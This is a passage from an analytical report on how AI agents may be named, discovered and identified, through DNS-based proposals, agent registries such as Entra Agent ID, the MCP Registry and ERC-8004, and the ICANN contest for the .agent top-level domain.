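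DNSid needs no registry operator in the ANS sense, because the accountable party publishes the record itself, but someone must run the log. Ihsanullah requires the log to be append-only and to supply proofs, but doesn't specify the technology or require public access. Two agents could therefore both have valid DNSid records even if anyone can read one agent's history and only the company's business partners can read the other's.

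The accountable party must be a person or organisation, so one agent can't name another and pass the responsibility along a chain. But the record gives a domain, which may reveal nothing about its holder. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy feature and accepts that finding the holder may require a request to a registrar or a legal process. The accountable party's domain can be the same as the agent's. A swindler could therefore buy a new domain and publish a valid record that uses it for both. How much that record would help a victim depends on what the registrar knows about its customer.

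### DNS-AID, Verisign's records and Groundmark

DNS-AID lets a program that already has a company's domain name discover the company's agents and learn how to reach them. The company publishes service records, a standard type of DNS record that gives connection details, under a reserved label on its domain, and the program looks there. DNS-AID comes from Infoblox, which sells DNS management to companies, and the Linux Foundation launched it as a project on 2 June.

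SecurityBrief UK describes DNS-AID and ANS as complementary: DNS-AID helps programs find an agent, and ANS addresses who the agent is. Their sponsors also treat them as complementary. GoDaddy has endorsed Infoblox's work, and Infoblox supports ANS. The designs still overlap, because ANS has its own DNS record for connection details. A company can publish both kinds of record without a technical conflict, but it then has to keep two sets of details up to date, and a program might read the set that the company forgot to update.

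Verisign, the operator of .com, has proposed two new types of DNS record for agents. Dedicated types would be tidier than text records, which many unrelated services already use, but DNS software and hosting companies would have to support them before anyone could use them. DNSid avoids this delay by using text records, and Ihsanullah outlines a possible move to a dedicated type later.

Groundmark has the least machinery of these designs. Noss and Jeftovic (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents*, would have each company publish its agent's public key in a text record. The agent signs every web request it makes. In their example, a purchasing agent at purchasing.acmecorp.example orders three items from a supplier. The supplier's server:

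- reads the agent's domain name in the signature
- checks that the agent signed the request within the last five minutes
- fetches the key from the DNS and checks the DNSSEC signature on it
- confirms that nobody has altered the order
- verifies the agent's signature with the key

If all this succeeds, the supplier knows that the order came from someone who controls the domain. Groundmark requires DNSSEC because a forged DNS record would defeat the scheme. This makes it stricter than ANS or DNSid, but also excludes companies until they set up DNSSEC for their domains.

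To revoke an agent, the company deletes the key. Other programs keep copies of DNS records for a limited time that the company sets. Noss and Jeftovic recommend five minutes or less, which would make revocation much faster than the worst case for ANS. However, only the company or someone else with control over its DNS can revoke the agent. Groundmark has no registry operator to remove an agent whose owner refuses to act.

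Groundmark also has no registry operator to vouch for anyone, and it allows anonymous agents. A supplier that wants more assurance can require an attestation, a signed statement from a third party that has checked some fact about the company. A second DNS record gives the attestation's location. *Groundmark Attestation Framework and Identity Service Provider Profile* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) sets out the role and obligations of these third parties. If most suppliers accepted attestations from only one or two of them, those firms would have much of the power that Groundmark takes away from registries.

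### Who does what, and who would gain

The table leaves out Verisign's record types. It also has no column for authorisation, because ANS, DNSid, DNS-AID and Groundmark all leave that to other systems.

| Proposal | Naming | Discovery | Identity | Main sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Adds a version number to a domain name | Publishes connection details and a feed that search services can index | Checks control of the domain and logs the declared version | GoDaddy, which sells domain names |
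| DNSid | Uses a domain name as it is | Not covered | Names the accountable party and links to keys, status and history | Identity Digital, which runs TLD registries, and its spin-out Known |
| DNS-AID | Uses a domain name as it is | Publishes connection details | Leaves this mostly to systems such as ANS | Infoblox, which sells DNS management |
| Groundmark | Uses a domain name as it is | Covers only keys and attestations | Ties each request to a domain; third parties may vouch for its holder | Groundmark and easyDNS, which sells domain names and DNS hosting |

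All these sponsors would benefit if agents came to depend on the DNS. In the same slides, Bladel compared the forecast of a billion agents with the roughly 350 million domain names that exist today. A billion agents could bring domain sellers far fewer than a billion registrations, because a company with a thousand agents can name them all under example.com and pay for one registration.

The number of domains agents need depends partly on the design. Ihsanullah's design lets an agent have a name under its company's domain or a domain of its own, such as billing-agent-acme.example. He points out that separate domains help keep an agent's pseudonymous identities apart. This benefits privacy and would also increase domain sales. The thirteen applicants for .agent are counting on similar demand.

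The designs have practical advantages, despite the commercial motive. Companies already have domains and staff who manage them, and domain names work everywhere. Anyone running an agent registry with its own naming system would first have to persuade the world to consult it. The DNS also lets a company keep its agents' names when it changes cloud provider. But the company would need to keep renewing the domain for as long as anyone relied on those names, because a stranger who bought the lapsed domain could pass the ANS test for domain control.

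### The Linux Foundation's part

ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. Its technical steering committee guides the specification and rules on disputes that others can't settle, while separate teams maintain the code. Huang has said he will join the committee. The eleven supporting organisations are Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, DistributedApps.ai, GoDaddy, HOL, Infoblox, OWASP, Radix, Salesforce and TrustModel.ai. The April draft lists five authors, each with one of these organisations as their affiliation.

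Some of the eleven sponsors have an obvious stake in the result. Radix runs TLD registries and DigiCert sells certificates. Others want to build on ANS. TrustModel.ai, for example, is tying its trust scores for agents to ANS identities. Having a neutral host doesn't settle whether sponsors like these could dominate the project.

The Linux Foundation announced that the specification was "now formalized", but the project's own website describes the published documents as drafts under active development. All seven still had version numbers of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 on 19 November, according to Le Fil IA. Three days earlier, a GoDaddy employee had proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not yet accepted the change.

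The foundation's authority covers the specification and the project's code, but it doesn't automatically cover the companies that use them to run registries. More than a year before the launch, GoDaddy's *Building Trust at Internet Scale* (2025) announced that the company was developing its own ANS registry. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) described ANS as a federated framework that would avoid proprietary registries and centralised control. The April design does permit any organisation to run a registry or a log, but it leaves a working federation of registries, and a standards body to govern it, to future work. It also defers decisions on how to allocate names, what to charge, how to settle disputes and who should look after the root certificates, which are much the same issues people fought over in the 1990s.

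A company unhappy with its ANS registry would be better off than an unhappy customer of Network Solutions was. It could keep payments.example.com and register the same name with another registry, if one existed and relying parties accepted its certificates. Some of the identifiers assigned by the first registry would not carry over.

### What the IETF has taken on

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so submission doesn't imply approval. Each draft lasts at most six months unless its author replaces it. The April draft of ANS was due to expire on 15 October and Groundmark's May draft on 25 November, while the June draft of DNSid runs until 31 December. Expiry matters less for ANS because the Linux Foundation now hosts its specification. New proposals keep arriving, including *ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026), which would let domain holders declare which agents may act for them and set a policy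 for agents without permission.

The IETF held a meeting on agent discovery in July 2026 and approved a working group, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), in October. The group will write a technical standard for discovery, along with documents on terminology, uses and architecture. Its charter commits the group only to consider building on the DNS and on multicast DNS, a related system that devices use to find one another on a local network. The charter doesn't adopt any existing proposal.

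In the charter's three examples, the standard should let a program in a shop find the shop's agents, an employee find the agents their employer provides, and a customer of example.org find all of example.org's agents. In each case the program already has a place to send its query. DNS-AID fits this work best because it too starts from a known domain.

The IETF group's scope excludes searching the wider internet for agents, so a program looking for the cheapest reliable payment agent from any company will still need a directory. The scope also excludes identity management and trust evaluation, which are the main functions of ANS and DNSid. The group therefore won't decide who may run a registry of agent identities, what evidence an accountable party must provide, or which certificates other programs should accept.

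The narrow scope makes sense because engineers can agree on the format of a DNS record without agreeing on who deserves trust, and a group that took on every subject at once might not finish any of them. The charter allows a later version of the group, or another group, to take up the excluded subjects. But it sets no deadlines, and the group was only a few weeks old when the IETF met in San Francisco in mid-November. Companies that want to deploy agents sooner will have to pick an identity scheme themselves. A payment company may end up publishing ANS, DNSid and Groundmark records for the same agent because it can't know which of them a customer's program will check.

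## Which registries name agents outside the domain name system?

Between May and mid-November 2026, organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, according to Microsoft (2026). An agent doesn't need a domain name to be listed there. Other groups have built public catalogues, indexes spread over many machines, and registries on blockchains. ICANN has little or no say over who gets a name in these systems.

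Control over such a registry depends on who may register an agent, who can remove an entry, who can change the rules, and whether a holder can take its name elsewhere. A holder who can't is in the same position as Network Solutions' customers in 1995, who couldn't move their names to another company.

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five early designs, including four of the systems below. Several of its authors also worked on one of these, the NANDA Index, and three worked for Cisco, which leads another. The comparison is most useful as a record of the designs in August 2025, because some have changed a lot since then.

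### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Many companies keep their employees' accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, and Entra Agent ID extends that system to AI agents. Each company has a separate area, called a tenant, where its administrators decide who can create agents.

Suppose a hotel chain buys an invoicing agent from a software supplier. The supplier has published a blueprint, a template from which Entra creates agents of the same kind. The chain's administrator adds the blueprint to the tenant and approves the permissions it needs. The supplier's service then uses the blueprint to ask Entra for a new agent identity. Entra generates a long identifier, and the chain can add a readable name and a sponsor. Microsoft defines a sponsor as the person or group accountable for the agent, whom security staff can contact after an incident.

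The agent has no password or key of its own. When it needs to open an invoice, the supplier's service presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and receives a token, a temporary digital pass. The service exchanges this token for a second one that identifies the agent. The hotel chain's document system uses the identifier in that second token to determine whether to give the agent access.

The supplier therefore keeps a credential for agents inside its customers' systems. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent made from it, in every customer's tenant. An attacker who broke into the supplier's systems could use the hotel chain's invoicing agent, with all the access the chain had given it.

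The hotel chain can protect itself by disabling the blueprint in its tenant, which stops all agents made from it from logging in. Deleting the blueprint is less suitable for emergencies because Microsoft warns that the background task that deletes its agents may start hours or days later. Administrators have 30 days to restore what they deleted. A sponsor can also disable or delete an agent but can't bring it back, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This suits an emergency because the employee responsible can stop an agent quickly, and someone else has to approve its return.

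Microsoft sets the rules the administrator works under, and it changed them quickly this year. It decided to move its agent registry from Entra to Agent 365 and leave only identities in Entra. In April, Microsoft announced in *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) that the old registry pages would close on 1 May, and acknowledged the short notice. On 1 May, in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), it gave customers until 15 June to re-register any agents they had registered through the old programming interface, or those agents would stop working.

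The change did not affect agents built with Microsoft's own tools. Customers who had built their own agents had 45 days, and Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements* reported that only organisations with an Agent 365 licence could use the new interface. Microsoft's limits also favour its own products. Other companies' platforms can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when they act without a signed-in user, but Microsoft's own platforms are exempt.

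Customers also have less choice about joining. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported in November that every new agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, gets an Entra identity and that administrators can't opt out. Microsoft is also giving Entra identities to agents that customers run on rival platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, once a customer connects the platform to Agent 365. This helps security teams see all their agents in one place, but it also means a company could stop using Microsoft's AI and still depend on Microsoft to identify its agents.

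An Entra identity works only in the tenant that created it, so a company that moves to another provider has to create new identities and update every system that recognised the old ones. Outsiders also can't look up these agents as they could a domain name, because the 50 million registrations are spread over many private lists. A hotel guest's travel program, for example, can't search any of them.

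### The MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its official public registry lists MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data, so it names agents less often than the services they use. For example, a payment company could offer its service as an MCP server, which other companies' agents could then find and call.

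For example, a developer with the username alice on GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, might want to register a weather server. She first publishes its code on npm, a public store of software packages, and includes the name io.github.alice/weather-server in the package. She then logs in through GitHub with the registry's publishing tool and submits a short description of the server. The registry checks that she may use names beginning with io.github.alice and that the package contains the matching name. Anyone can then search for the server and learn where to download it.

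The registry doesn't store the code, and it relies on npm and similar stores to scan packages for malware. By 24 May 2026 it listed 9,652 servers, according to gentic.news.

A company can use its domain name instead. If it proves that it controls example.com by placing a key in the DNS or on its website, it can publish under com.example. In 2025, Singh and colleagues described a system in which domain holders also needed a GitHub account, but the current Model Context Protocol rules treat proof of domain control as a separate way to log in. Alice's name depends on GitHub's control of usernames, and the company's depends on the DNS.

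The registry also used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name and overwrite its existing servers, but now only an owner can.

*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from the Model Context Protocol project, allows maintainers to remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities, and tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The policy counts hacking tools as illegal content, so maintainers might remove some tools that security testers use legitimately. Publishers can appeal a removal by opening a public issue on the project's GitHub page, but the policy doesn't provide for an independent reviewer.

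The maintainers usually remove an entry by marking it "deleted". Its details stay available except in extreme cases, such as when the description itself is unlawful. This leaves a public record of what they removed, but it also makes the effect of a removal depend on how other people's software treats deleted entries.

Most of that software belongs to operators of downstream catalogues, who copy the registry and add features such as user ratings and security scans. GitHub and Anthropic both run one. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests copying the list about once an hour and keeping each server's status up to date. But an operator can ignore a deletion or hide a server that the official registry still lists. If most users search through a few big catalogues, their operators will have more influence than the official maintainers.

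A registry working group maintains the official list. MCP itself now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations in October, less than a year after its launch. Foundation ownership makes it harder for Anthropic to change the protocol alone, but it gives publishers few guarantees about the registry. The registry has been in preview since September 2025, and its maintainers still warn in the documentation that they may reset the data and don't promise to keep it online.

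Dissatisfied publishers have a fairly good way to leave. Model Context Protocol (2025) released the registry's software under a permissive licence, so another group could start a rival catalogue with the same names. A company that publishes under com.example could prove its claim there in the same way, and so could Alice, as long as she kept her GitHub account.

### The NANDA Index

Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes an index that would cover agents in many separate registries. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue that the DNS updates too slowly for agents that move every few seconds. They propose keeping very little in the index and storing frequently changing data elsewhere.

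An independent payment agent might register in an index as @paybot. Its owner would write a document called AgentFacts, which lists what the agent can do and where to reach it. Trusted issuers would sign the claims in the document. An industry body, for example, might certify that the agent can handle card payments. The owner could store the document on its own website or with a third party. The index would hold only a signed record of at most 120 bytes, with the agent's identifier and links to the document. A billion such records would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

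A travel program looking for @paybot would get this record from the index and check its signature. It would then fetch the AgentFacts, check who had signed each claim, and read the agent's current address. The address might be valid for six hours or for only 30 seconds, depending on how often the agent moves. A program that wanted to hide its interest from the agent's owner could instead fetch a copy of the AgentFacts from a third party, which Raskar and colleagues estimate would add 30 to 60 milliseconds.

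These figures are design targets. The paper lists private lookups and rapid address changes as only partly specified. It also claims revocation in under a second, using credentials that last less than five minutes. Short lifetimes alone can't achieve this, because a program could go on accepting a credential for minutes after the issuer withdrew it. To reject it sooner, the program would have to check the issuer's list of revoked credentials every time, and the issuer would have to keep that list online and current.

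The names show how the designers would divide control. An individual would register directly, as @paybot does. A government could have names such as @japan:shop. A company could list its agents as @company:shop, or list only @company and make everyone go through its own agent store. Raskar and colleagues call this a quilt because each company or government would keep its own rules and the index would connect them. This could persuade large companies to join, but it would give their agents no more independence than before, since an agent's developer couldn't take the name @company:shop elsewhere if the company deleted it.

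Whoever runs the index would still have to decide which of several firms called Acme gets @acme. An agent removed from the index would lose new customers first, because two agents that have already found each other don't need the index until their session expires.

### AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service

AGNTCY is a Linux Foundation project led by Cisco. In June 2026, Williams counted more than 65 organisations supporting it. AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service computes each record's address from the record's contents, rather than assigning names in the usual sense.

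To list its agent, a payment company would write a record describing the agent's skills and any conditions, such as its costs or the models it needs. Software would then compute the record's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint that would serve as the record's address. The company would sign the record with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to the signer's identity, and upload the record to a directory server.

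The servers share a distributed hash table, a lookup table divided among them. One part links each skill to the fingerprints of records that list it, and another links each fingerprint to the servers that have a copy of the record. No server needs the whole table, because each one can pass a query to another that is closer to the answer. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance, so a search across a million servers takes about 20 steps.

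A travel program that needs card payments would look up that skill in the table to get a set of fingerprints. It would fetch the short records behind them, discard the unsuitable ones, and download the full record for one of the rest from any server that has it. It could then recompute the fingerprint to check that the server hadn't altered the record.

Singh and colleagues say this design escapes Zooko's triangle, the supposed rule that a naming system can't be decentralised, secure and readable by humans all at once. That seems too generous. The fingerprint is decentralised and secure, but nobody could remember it. The readable part is a set of labels attached to the record, and the fingerprint doesn't stop two companies from both using the label "Acme Payments". A relying party has to tell them apart by their signatures. The fingerprint also changes whenever a company edits its record,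 so a program that saved the old one would keep finding the old description.

An operator can delete a record from its own server, but no single operator can delete it from the whole system because other servers may keep their copies. This protects fraudsters as well as companies facing unfair removal. Operators can run their servers in a "secure mode" that accepts connections only from approved machines. If the largest operators approved only one another, a newcomer running the same software could still be invisible to most users.

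### ERC-8004

Singh and colleagues concede that Sigstore is partly centralised, and suggest that AGNTCY could also record its signatures on a blockchain through ERC-8004. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its three registries, for identity, reputation and validation, are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain.

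To register an agent, a payment company sends a request to the identity contract from its blockchain account and pays a network fee. The contract creates a numbered token that belongs to that account and stores a link to a file describing the agent. The agent's full identifier specifies the blockchain, the contract's address and the token's number. A travel program with that identifier reads the link from the contract and fetches the file to find out how to reach the agent. The file also contains a readable name, but other agents can use the same name.

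After a payment, the customer can post a score to the reputation contract. A fraudster could cheaply open many blockchain accounts and pose as a crowd of satisfied customers, so the travel program should give weight only to scores from accounts it has some reason to trust. For more specific checks, the agent's owner can use the validation contract to ask a chosen validator to examine a piece of work. The validator posts a result between 0 and 100, and how much weight a high result deserves depends on the validator's own reputation.

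The company owns its token and can transfer it. This is convenient when one business buys another, but a fraudster could also buy an agent with years of good scores, which would stay attached to the same number under the new owner. A careful relying party would check when the token was last transferred.

The standard doesn't give an administrator the power to delete other people's entries, but the company hosting an entry's description file can take it offline, leaving the entry pointing to nothing. A contract's developers may also have kept the ability to upgrade its code, which would let them give themselves the power to remove entries later. A company should therefore check who controls upgrades before relying on the contract.

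### Who controls each registry

The answers for the NANDA Index describe its 2025 design.

| Registry | Who may register? | Who can remove an entry? | Who can change the rules? | Can a holder leave with its name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | People and services that the customer's administrator authorises | The customer's administrators, or the agent's owner or sponsor | Microsoft; administrators set policies within their tenant | No, the identity works in only one tenant |
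| MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account or a domain | The maintainers, who usually mark it "deleted"; downstream operators control their own copies | The registry's working group | Largely, because other catalogues can accept the same proof of a domain or GitHub account |
| NANDA Index | Individuals directly; companies and governments for their own agents | The index's operator, or the company whose name the agent is under | The project for the index; companies for their own registries | No, though the holder can move its AgentFacts to another host |
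| Agent Directory Service | Anyone whose record a server accepts | Each operator, from its own server only | The AGNTCY project for the software; operators for admission to their servers | Yes, but the address changes with every edit |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone with a blockchain account who pays the fee | Nobody but the owner can empty it, unless the contract's code allows it | Whoever can upgrade the contract, if anyone can | It can change hosts, but the number belongs to one contract |

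Few people will query a distributed table or read a blockchain themselves; they will use a search service instead. Even if a registry has no central operator, the company behind a popular search service could cut an agent off from customers by omitting it from results, although the agent would keep its permanent identifier.

Owners can reduce this risk by listing an agent in several registries and signing every entry with the same key. A relying party that has saved the key could still recognise the agent after one operator drops it. This wouldn't work with Entra, where the agents have no keys of their own.

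## Who will run the .agent domain?

The .agent domain doesn't exist yet, so nobody can register a name such as payments.agent. ICANN takes applications for new top-level domains only in occasional rounds, and the one that closed on 12 August 2026 was the first since 2012. It received 1,615 applications. ICANN named the applicants on 7 October, and thirteen had applied for .agent. CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* reported that .agent had replaced .app as the most contested domain. The fee is $227,000 per application (ICANN, 2026), so at full price the thirteen applicants have paid about $3 million in total.

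### The applicants

The thirteen applicants include the large AI companies OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google applied through its subsidiary Charleston Road Registry. The applicants also include XYZ.COM and Radix, which run TLDs for profit, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*. Sugue (2026) reported in *Identity Digital bids for 216 new internet suffixes* that Identity Digital, the company behind DNSid, also wants .agent. Unusually, the Agent Community Foundation, a membership organisation for people who build and operate agents, hopes to win without bidding.

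The companies' other applications give some idea of what they want. OpenAI applied for 15 domains. Several are product names, but .agent, .model, .skill and .mcp are words the whole industry uses. Google's 39 include .agent, .api and .mcp. XYZ.COM applied for 139 domains on many subjects, so .agent may be just another product to sell. Radix said in an announcement on CircleID that it fully intends to operate all 46 of the domains it applied for. Radix's *Press resources* group .agent with .agentic and .robotics as AI domains.

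Under ICANN's *Module 3 Application Submission*, part of the rulebook for applicants, a company may not run a generic word as a top-level domain for its own exclusive use. If OpenAI or Google won .agent, it would have to let other companies register names, though it would have a lot of say over the price and conditions.

Fewer applicants may be competing for .agent now than in October. Applicants could name a second-choice domain in advance and had 14 days after the disclosure to switch to it. Across the whole round, 152 applications were switched to another domain and nine others were withdrawn, according to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*. Any applicant that switched from .agent will appear as "Deactivated" under .agent in ICANN's *Applications* database.

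### How ICANN chooses

ICANN never compares the thirteen applicants to decide which would run .agent best. It first checks whether each applicant is fit to run any TLD. According to *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*, a guide published by the Foundation's own community, Agent Community, reviewers look for crimes and repeated cybersquatting over the past ten years and examine the applicant's finances and technical plans. These checks take around six months, and companies like Google and OpenAI are unlikely to fail them.

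Outsiders can intervene while the checks go on. Evaluators will consider public comments submitted before 16 March 2027. Formal objections opened on 17 November 2026 and close on the same March date, as Guillon (2026), in *New gTLDs*, noted. There are four grounds:

- **String confusion:** the proposed domain is too similar to another one. If the objector wins, the two domains go into the same contest.
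- **Legal rights:** the domain infringes a trademark or similar right.
- **Limited public interest:** anyone may object on this ground.
- **Community:** an established institution objects on behalf of a clearly defined community.

The World Intellectual Property Organization hears the first two kinds of objection, and the International Chamber of Commerce hears the others. An application that loses an objection on any of the last three grounds cannot proceed. Separately, member governments of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee can issue early warnings about applications they consider sensitive.

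If more than one applicant for .agent remains, ICANN allows only two ways to choose between them. A community applicant can ask for Community Priority Evaluation, in which an expert panel decides whether it deserves priority over the other applicants. If no applicant wins priority this way, ICANN auctions the domain.

In the 2012 round, according to the Agent Community guide, 218 of 234 contests ended in private auctions, where the winner's money went to the losers. Some companies applied for domains they didn't want, because they could profit from losing. ICANN has now banned private auctions, joint ventures and any other private settlement, and it may disqualify rivals who even discuss their contest with each other.

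The ban removes the incentive to apply in order to lose. It also stops OpenAI, Google and the Foundation from agreeing to run .agent together, even though other companies might trust a jointly run registry more than one that belongs to a competitor.

### The points system

The Foundation has to score at least 12 of 16 points in Community Priority Evaluation. ICANN's *Community Priority Evaluation (CPE) Vendor Evaluation Guide* (2026) divides the points among four criteria.

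| Criterion | Points | What the panel looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Community establishment | 6 | An organised, active community that outsiders knew about before applications opened, and that is likely to last |
| Nexus | 4 | A close match between the domain and the community's name |
| Registration policies | 2 | Limits on who can register a name and which names they can choose |
| Community endorsement | 4 | Support from most of the community, without relevant opposition |

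If only one community applicant passes, it gets the domain, however much its rivals would have paid. If two or more pass, they bid against one another. If none passes, all the remaining applicants go to auction. Before the application window closed, Esther Dyson, an adviser to the Foundation, knew of no other community applicant for .agent.

The panel can't start until ICANN has dealt with all objections and appeals in the contest. If nobody objects and ICANN is ready to proceed as soon as the objection period ends, the Foundation would have 30 days to request the evaluation and pay a fee of $50,000 to $80,000. ICANN expects the panel to take 90 to 180 days, so the earliest result would come between about July and October 2027. An applicant that fails has 21 days to challenge the result, and different panellists would reply within 30 days. If there are also a few objections, an auction could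 easily be delayed until 2028.

### What the Foundation proposes

Balázs Nemethi, who founded the Agent Community Foundation and submitted its application for .agent, previously worked on digital identity and on the checks that banks make on their customers. In *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, Nemethi (2026) starts from the problem that customers can't tell an agent that represents a real business from one that only appears to. The Foundation would therefore require an identifiable person or organisation to accept responsibility for the agents under each .agent name. Anyone dealing with one of those agents could verify that somebody has accepted responsibility for it.

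Nemethi wants accountability to be public but the accountable person's identity to stay private until there is a real need to reveal it, so customers wouldn't necessarily learn who that person is. This would protect a developer who doesn't want a home address online. But customers would have to trust the registry's identity check without being able to repeat it, and somebody would have to decide when a need is real.

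Under DNSid, any domain holder can already publish a record that names an accountable party. The Foundation's rule would make this compulsory throughout one TLD. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* compares that TLD to .edu, which shows that a site belongs to an accredited university. The comparison explains the appeal, but checking a university's accreditation is easier than establishing who is behind a small software business.

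The Foundation wrote its registration policies as proposed contract terms. If it wins, its rules on who may register and which names they may choose would become part of its agreement with ICANN, in a section called Specification 12, and ICANN could enforce them. The Foundation couldn't drop the rules later to sell more names, or escape them by transferring the registry. A commercial winner might announce equally strict rules, but it could later change them unless they were in its contract.

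Enforcing strict rules could give the registry a lot of information. When a user of Product Hunt, a site where people promote new technology products, asked how the Foundation would handle bad actors, Nemethi replied that it planned its own infrastructure "to track each deployment to our best abilities", but gave no details. A registry that tracked every deployment would know much more about its customers than an ordinary domain registry does. Another user wanted a price cap fixed from the start, in case the registry became exploitative once people stopped paying attention.

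### Dyson's argument for compulsory insurance

Dyson was the founding chair of ICANN's board, from 1998 to 2000. She discloses that she is a named adviser to the Foundation and supports its bid, though she says she has no financial interest in it.

She argues that the threats people use to regulate one another don't work on AI. People fear prison and death, but an AI agent can be copied or altered and doesn't suffer when someone switches it off. The best way to hold somebody accountable for an agent is therefore to link it to people who have something to lose, often through the organisations they control. She wants a coalition of knowledgeable outsiders to set the rules, not the companies that profit from agents.

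ICANN wouldn't be that regulator, as Dyson describes it as fairly laissez-faire, leaving most questions about registrants' identity and conduct to each registry. But a registry with an ICANN contract can impose strict rules within its own TLD. Dyson compares her ideal version of .agent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires public companies to have outside audits. The .agent registry would apply "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' checks on their customers.

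She would also require anyone who registers a .agent name to carry some kind of liability insurance. She reasons that an insurer's opinion of an agent is worth more than a marketing firm's because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the agent. Insurance would make registration slower and more expensive, which she regards as "good friction" because it would discourage careless and dishonest applicants. Insurance could also mean that someone is able to compensate a victim.

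This is a clever way to get careful checks without making a small registry do them all. But the cost would fall hardest on hobbyists and new companies, and insurers might refuse to cover kinds of agent they don't understand, which would leave them deciding who gets a name. A policy might also exclude deliberate fraud, and then it wouldn't help the victims of an insured swindler. Dyson offers compulsory insurance as her own idea, and the Foundation may not adopt it.

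She thinks .agent will mainly be used for agents that serve individuals and small firms, because large businesses will have their own contracts and security checks. Individuals and small firms are the least able to investigate an agent themselves. But a fraudster who can't get a .agent name can still buy a .com, so the rules would protect only customers who had learned to look for .agent.

### Is there an agent community?

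Critics suspect that community priority is a way to get a valuable word without paying for it. ICANN partly shares this concern, since its instructions to the panel warn against giving priority to unqualified applicants for "a coveted generic string". Dyson acknowledges that the Foundation lacks the money to win an auction.

Nemethi replies that the community began on 3 January 2025, well over a year before the application window opened, and wasn't created for the sake of .agent. It runs events, publishes a newsletter and develops a technical specification for finding agents. He says all this would continue if ICANN rejected the bid. But the mission statement Dyson quotes is about making .agent for AI what .edu is for education. The community seems to be real, and winning the domain seems to have been one of its main purposes.

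Its size is harder to interpret. Nemethi reports nearly 30,000 members, but membership is free and he told Dyson that signing up takes less than a minute. The Foundation also sought endorsements from Product Hunt's users, who may have had little to do with it before. The number therefore shows that many people like the idea, but it is much weaker evidence of how many take part. The signed letters from organisations such as Hugging Face, Replit and Brave are better evidence. According to the Agent Community guide, a letter counts only if the panel can verify it and the signer explains how and why it reached its position.

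After stepping down as ICANN's chair, Dyson supported its At-Large committee, which was supposed to represent ordinary internet users. She found that the committee struggled to interest them because domain names mattered so little in their lives. The Foundation may have the same difficulty. If most of its members are equally uninterested in how a registry works, a small group of active members would end up running .agent.

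The Foundation is most likely to lose points on nexus. ICANN awards all four points only if the general public would associate the word with the community, and two if the word also has another common meaning. Most people have heard of estate agents, travel agents and secret agents, and Nemethi calls "agent" a common English word. If the panel gives it two points, the Foundation can lose only two more and still pass. It would lose both to significant opposition from relevant organisations, even with majority support, and would then need full marks on everything else.

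Two bids from 2012 show how an application can fail. An applicant for .music had letters from 42 organisations, but the panel found that they had never acted together as one community and gave it no points for community establishment. An applicant for .gay got no points for nexus, partly because the word "gay" describes far more people than the community the applicant had defined. The Foundation is better placed on the first problem because its members already belong to a single organisation. The second could hurt its bid because many people who build agents have never joined.

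The rules are more generous than in 2012, when the pass mark was 14 and five applications reached it. Kathy Kleiman, a co-founder of ICANN's constituency for non-commercial users, objected in 2025 to how ICANN had rewritten the test. She complained, among other things, that the panel now measures majority support against the community as the applicant defines it, and warned that a well-organised club of Cherokee car enthusiasts might outscore the Cherokee Nation. By the same logic, the Foundation could easily show majority support if it defined the community as its own members, but that community would match the word "agent" less well. Defining the community as everyone who builds agents would improve the match, but the Foundation's 30,000 members would then look like a small minority.

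Winning priority doesn't guarantee that a community will benefit. CircleID's *ICANN’s Community TLD Policy Faces Renewed Scrutiny as 2026 gTLD Round Advances* reported that BRS Media, an internet company, asked ICANN on 4 November to commission an independent review of the community domains from 2012. BRS Media's chief executive, George Bundy, argued that a registry can keep to its contract "and still fail the community it was supposedly created to serve". ICANN had already told him in July that it has no way to retire a community domain just because few people use it.

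Bundy accepts that low registration numbers alone shouldn't end a registry, since a small one may serve a small community well. But his complaint matters for .agent because, if the Foundation won and its strict rules attracted hardly anyone, nobody else could run the domain as long as the Foundation kept to its contract.

### If .agent goes to auction

In an ICANN auction, the auctioneer raises the price in rounds until only one bidder is left. That bidder pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. For example, if one company would pay up to $50 million for .agent and its last rival would pay up to $30 million, the first company wins and pays about $30 million. The money goes to ICANN's grant programme.

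Prices in the last round varied widely. Amazon paid $4.6 million for .buy, while .app sold for $25 million and .shop for $41.5 million. CircleID's *What ICANN’s Contention Sets Reveal About New gTLD Values* warns that the number of bidders is a weak guide to the price, so thirteen applicants won't necessarily set a record, and even a single determined rival can push the price very high.

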